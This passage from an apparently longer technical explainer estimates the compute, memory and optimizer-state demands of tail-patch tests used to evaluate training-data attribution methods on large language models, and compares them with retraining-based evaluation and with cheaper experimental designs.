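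As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, 2 to make the predictions and 4 to compute the gradients. A C4 passage has at most 2,048 tokens, so the steps take at most

$$54{,}150 \times 6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 2{,}048 \approx 5.3 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. Pretraining on two passes through 160 billion tokens took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$, so the test adds at most 0.035%. These are rough estimates from the published settings, not figures that Chang and colleagues report. But the proportion is easy to check, because 54,150 passages would fill only 53 of the 187,000 batches in the pretraining run.

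The real figure may be several times lower, because the average C4 passage has about 440 tokens, unless the code pads every passage to full length. Measuring the probabilities adds less than 1%, because the prompts are short and need no gradients.

AI2's *OLMo-core*, a library for training language models, lists a speed of 9,500 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one GPU would take a little over 3 hours to run the test and about 9,400 hours to do the pretraining.

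Comparing several methods multiplies the number of training steps. Chang and colleagues tested five on C4. A control with random passages, like the one in *STRIDE*, would add another 54,150 steps with ten passages per query, but all five methods could share it. The total would still be only about 0.2% of pretraining. If two methods retrieve the same passage for a query, the experimenter needs to test it only once.

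Training on all k proponents in one batch cuts the number of steps by a factor of k. For OLMo-3-7B, Li and colleagues took 1,000 steps with eight passages each instead of 8,000 steps with one. The model still processes the same text, so the number of operations hardly changes. Batching saves time by reducing the number of weight updates, restorations and measurements, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

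### How does this compare with retraining?

In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues trained 500 models to compute the linear datamodeling score and 2,550 for their leave-one-out check. This was feasible because GPT2-small has only 124 million parameters. The leave-one-out runs also needed little compute because each used only about 1,000 passages.

The next table applies the same rule of thumb to each experiment, assuming that the 500 models were each trained for three passes through their data, as the leave-one-out models were.

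| Work | Parameters | Amount of training | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-patch test of one method on C4 | 8 billion | 54,150 steps | at most $5 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Leave-one-out | 124 million | 2,550 small runs | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Linear datamodeling score | 124 million | 500 runs on half the data | $7 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Pretraining | 8 billion | 1 run | $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ |

The 500 runs took over ten times as many operations as the tail-patch test, even though the model was about 65 times smaller. Repeating them with the 8-billion-parameter model would take as many operations as 250 pretraining runs, or about 700,000 times as many as the tail-patch test.

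This comparison slightly favors the tail-patch test, because once researchers have the 500 models, they can score any number of attribution methods with almost no further training, whereas each new method needs its own tail-patch steps. This makes no practical difference for a large model if researchers are comparing only a few methods.

### What does the operation count leave out?

A GPU that can run a model may not have enough memory to take a training step. Running an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes 16 GB. Training it in 32-bit precision takes 32 GB for the weights and another 32 GB for the gradients. *LLMTailor* (2026) explains that Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight, which together take twice as much space as the weights. That adds 64 GB, for a total of 128 GB before counting the model's activations.

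Adafactor needs much less storage. For a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 weights, a size that occurs in Chang and colleagues' model, it can store one number for each row and one for each column, or 20,480 numbers instead of 67 million.

Using 16-bit weights saves memory but can make the test unreliable. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a step should change such a weight by 0.00001, the result rounds back to the old value. Even the best passages could therefore score near zero if the experimenter updates bfloat16 weights directly. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the update avoids this.

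Restoring the weights also takes time. If the backup is in main memory and moves to the GPU at 50 GB per second, copying 32 GB takes 0.64 seconds. Doing this 54,150 times takes almost 10 hours, about three times as long as the training steps. The imbalance is much worse for a 30-token Wikipedia sentence, because the arithmetic for the step would take only about 3 milliseconds at the speed above. Keeping the backup on the GPU makes restoring far faster but uses another 32 GB of GPU memory.

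The steps are also awkward to run in parallel. In pretraining, many GPUs work on the same batch and share one update, but the original tail-patch test requires a separate update for every proponent, each from the same starting weights. Several groups of GPUs can work on different queries at once, but each group needs a full copy of the model.

For Apertus-70B, Li and colleagues split each layer's calculations across four H200 GPUs. They trained on 48 proponents per query but processed only three at a time, adding up the gradients from all 16 groups before updating the weights once, to avoid holding the activations for all 48 passages in memory. By the same rule of thumb, their 1,000 queries took at most $1.0 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about twice the upper bound for Chang and colleagues' test.

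The four GPUs have about 600 GB of memory in total. In 32-bit precision, the weights and gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 560 GB, and Adam's averages would take another 560 GB. The test must therefore have used lower precision, an optimizer that stores less, or memory outside the GPUs. Li and colleagues give the learning rate for the step but don't name the optimizer.

### Can someone repeat the original step on a released model?

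Taking the step that pretraining would have taken next requires the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights. Developers save this state so that they can resume an interrupted run, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) finds that it takes up most of a checkpoint. Running the model doesn't require it, so releases often leave it out. For example, the *Proof Pilot* release of 32-billion-parameter checkpoints says it doesn't include optimizer states.

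It is less clear whether optimizer states are available for the two large models that Li and colleagues tested, Apertus and Olmo 3. Swiss AI lists the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and documentation among the resources it released with Apertus. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post about that release, lists training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Neither list includes optimizer states, but they may still be in the checkpoint files, so an experimenter should check those files before planning a test.

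Some models have no matching optimizer state. According to AI2's *OLMo* repository, the final 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models are averages of the weights from several runs. Each run had its own optimizer state, and none of these states matches the averaged weights.

Starting the optimizer with an empty state changes the test. On its first step, Adam has seen only one gradient $g$, so after its usual correction for starting at zero, the update to each weight is

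$$-\eta\, \frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}} = -\eta\, \text{sign}(g)$$

With a fresh Adam state, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, however small its gradient. In the earlier two-weight example, where the query gradient is (3, 4), plain gradient descent gives a gain of 90 for passage A and 5 for passage B. With Adam, A's gradient of (30, 0) produces an update of (1, 0) and B's gradient of (0.6, 0.8) produces (1, 1), so A gains 3 and B gains 7.

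Developers also restart optimizers from scratch, but they don't judge the result after one step. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) continued training from the Apertus 1.0 weights with an empty optimizer state, because the new parts of the model had no saved state. It raised the learning rate gradually from zero over 4.2 billion tokens. A tail-patch test can't include such a warm-up because it takes only one training step.

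The test would be difficult to run on Apertus even with the saved optimizer state. Its pretraining optimizer, AdEMAMix, combines a fast and a slow average of past gradients, and *Apertus 1.5* keeps the same momentum settings. In *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024), a typical setting for the slow average is 0.9999, which gives a new gradient a weight of 0.0001 in that average. Most of a faithful step would come from earlier batches. To isolate the proponent's effect, the experimenter would have to subtract the effect of a step with the same saved state and a different passage.

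When the optimizer state is missing, plain gradient descent is at least easy to describe and reproduce. It measures how the released weights respond to a passage, but its step differs from the one the original training run would have taken next.

### Why does the ranking cost more than the test?

A gradient-based method has to compute a gradient for every candidate passage, whereas the test needs gradients only for the top few. For C4, the method has to process 160 billion tokens, which takes about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly 1,400 times the limit for testing one method.

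The shortened gradients also need storage. Chang and colleagues' index for C4 took up 87 TB, with 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages.

In *LoRIF*, preparing the index took 68 to 72 hours on one H200 for OLMo-3-7B and 180 to 200 hours on two H200s for Apertus-70B. These indexes cover only 2.2 million and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, which Li and colleagues had shortened to save time. The tail-patch test for OLMo-3-7B used at most 8,000 of those examples per method. Computing their gradients at the same speed as the indexing would take about 15 minutes.

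Compressing the gradients more heavily saves storage but little preparation time. For LoGRA on OLMo-3-7B, preparation took about 68 hours at all four compression levels that Li and colleagues tried, because computing the gradients took nearly all of that time.

An index lets a method score new queries without another pass through the training data. On GPT2-small, LoGRA used a 575 GiB index to score all the training passages for 487 queries in about 3.5 minutes. EK-FAC stored only 2.1 GiB but took 20 hours because it had to recompute the training gradients.

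For BM25, testing can easily take more compute than ranking. A keyword index needs no gradients, so the tail-patch steps may be the only part of the experiment that needs a GPU.

### What can a group with few resources leave out?

The simplest way to reduce computation is to test fewer queries. Computation falls in proportion to the number of queries, but the confidence intervals widen by the square root of the reduction. With Li and colleagues' 1,000 queries for OLMo-3-7B, the best version of LoRIF scored 0.44 points higher than LoGRA. With 100 queries, the margins of error on the two scores would grow to roughly 0.22 and 0.13, but the difference would probably still be clear. On Apertus-70B, the more compressed version of LoRIF scored only 0.085 points higher than LoGRA, a difference that would probably be undetectable with 100 queries. A small sample also leaves few queries for comparing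 methods within subgroups, such as rare and common facts.

Reducing k from 10 to 1 cuts the number of steps by a factor of ten, but then only the top proponent for each query gets tested. Picking one proponent at random from each query's top ten takes just as few steps, and it estimates the same average as the full test if that test gives each proponent its own step. The estimate is noisier, though, because one passage may be much better or worse than the other nine.

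For a fixed number of steps, one random passage for each of 500 queries will often give a more precise average than ten passages for each of 50 queries. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the average change between queries, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of the changes within a query's top ten. With $B$ steps in total, the variances of the two estimates are

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B} \quad \text{(one random passage)}, \qquad \frac{10\,\sigma_b^2}{B} \quad \text{(all ten passages)}$$

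The random design is better unless the variance within lists is more than nine times the variance between queries. But it can't show how the effect changes from the first passage to the tenth for any one query.

The experimenter can also update only some of the weights. Updating the last 4 of 32 layers cuts the memory for gradients and optimizer state to roughly an eighth and makes restoring the weights about eight times as fast. It also saves more than half of the arithmetic, because the gradient calculation can stop before it reaches the earlier layers.

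Updating only some of the layers changes what the test measures. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the gain in log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each updated weight, so freezing a layer removes its terms. If the encyclopedia entry on Carleton College mainly affects the early layers, updating only the last four could make it seem useless. This could also favour an attribution method that uses gradients from the same four layers. An experimenter can check for these problems by updating all the weights for a small sample of queries and seeing whether the methods keep the same ranking.
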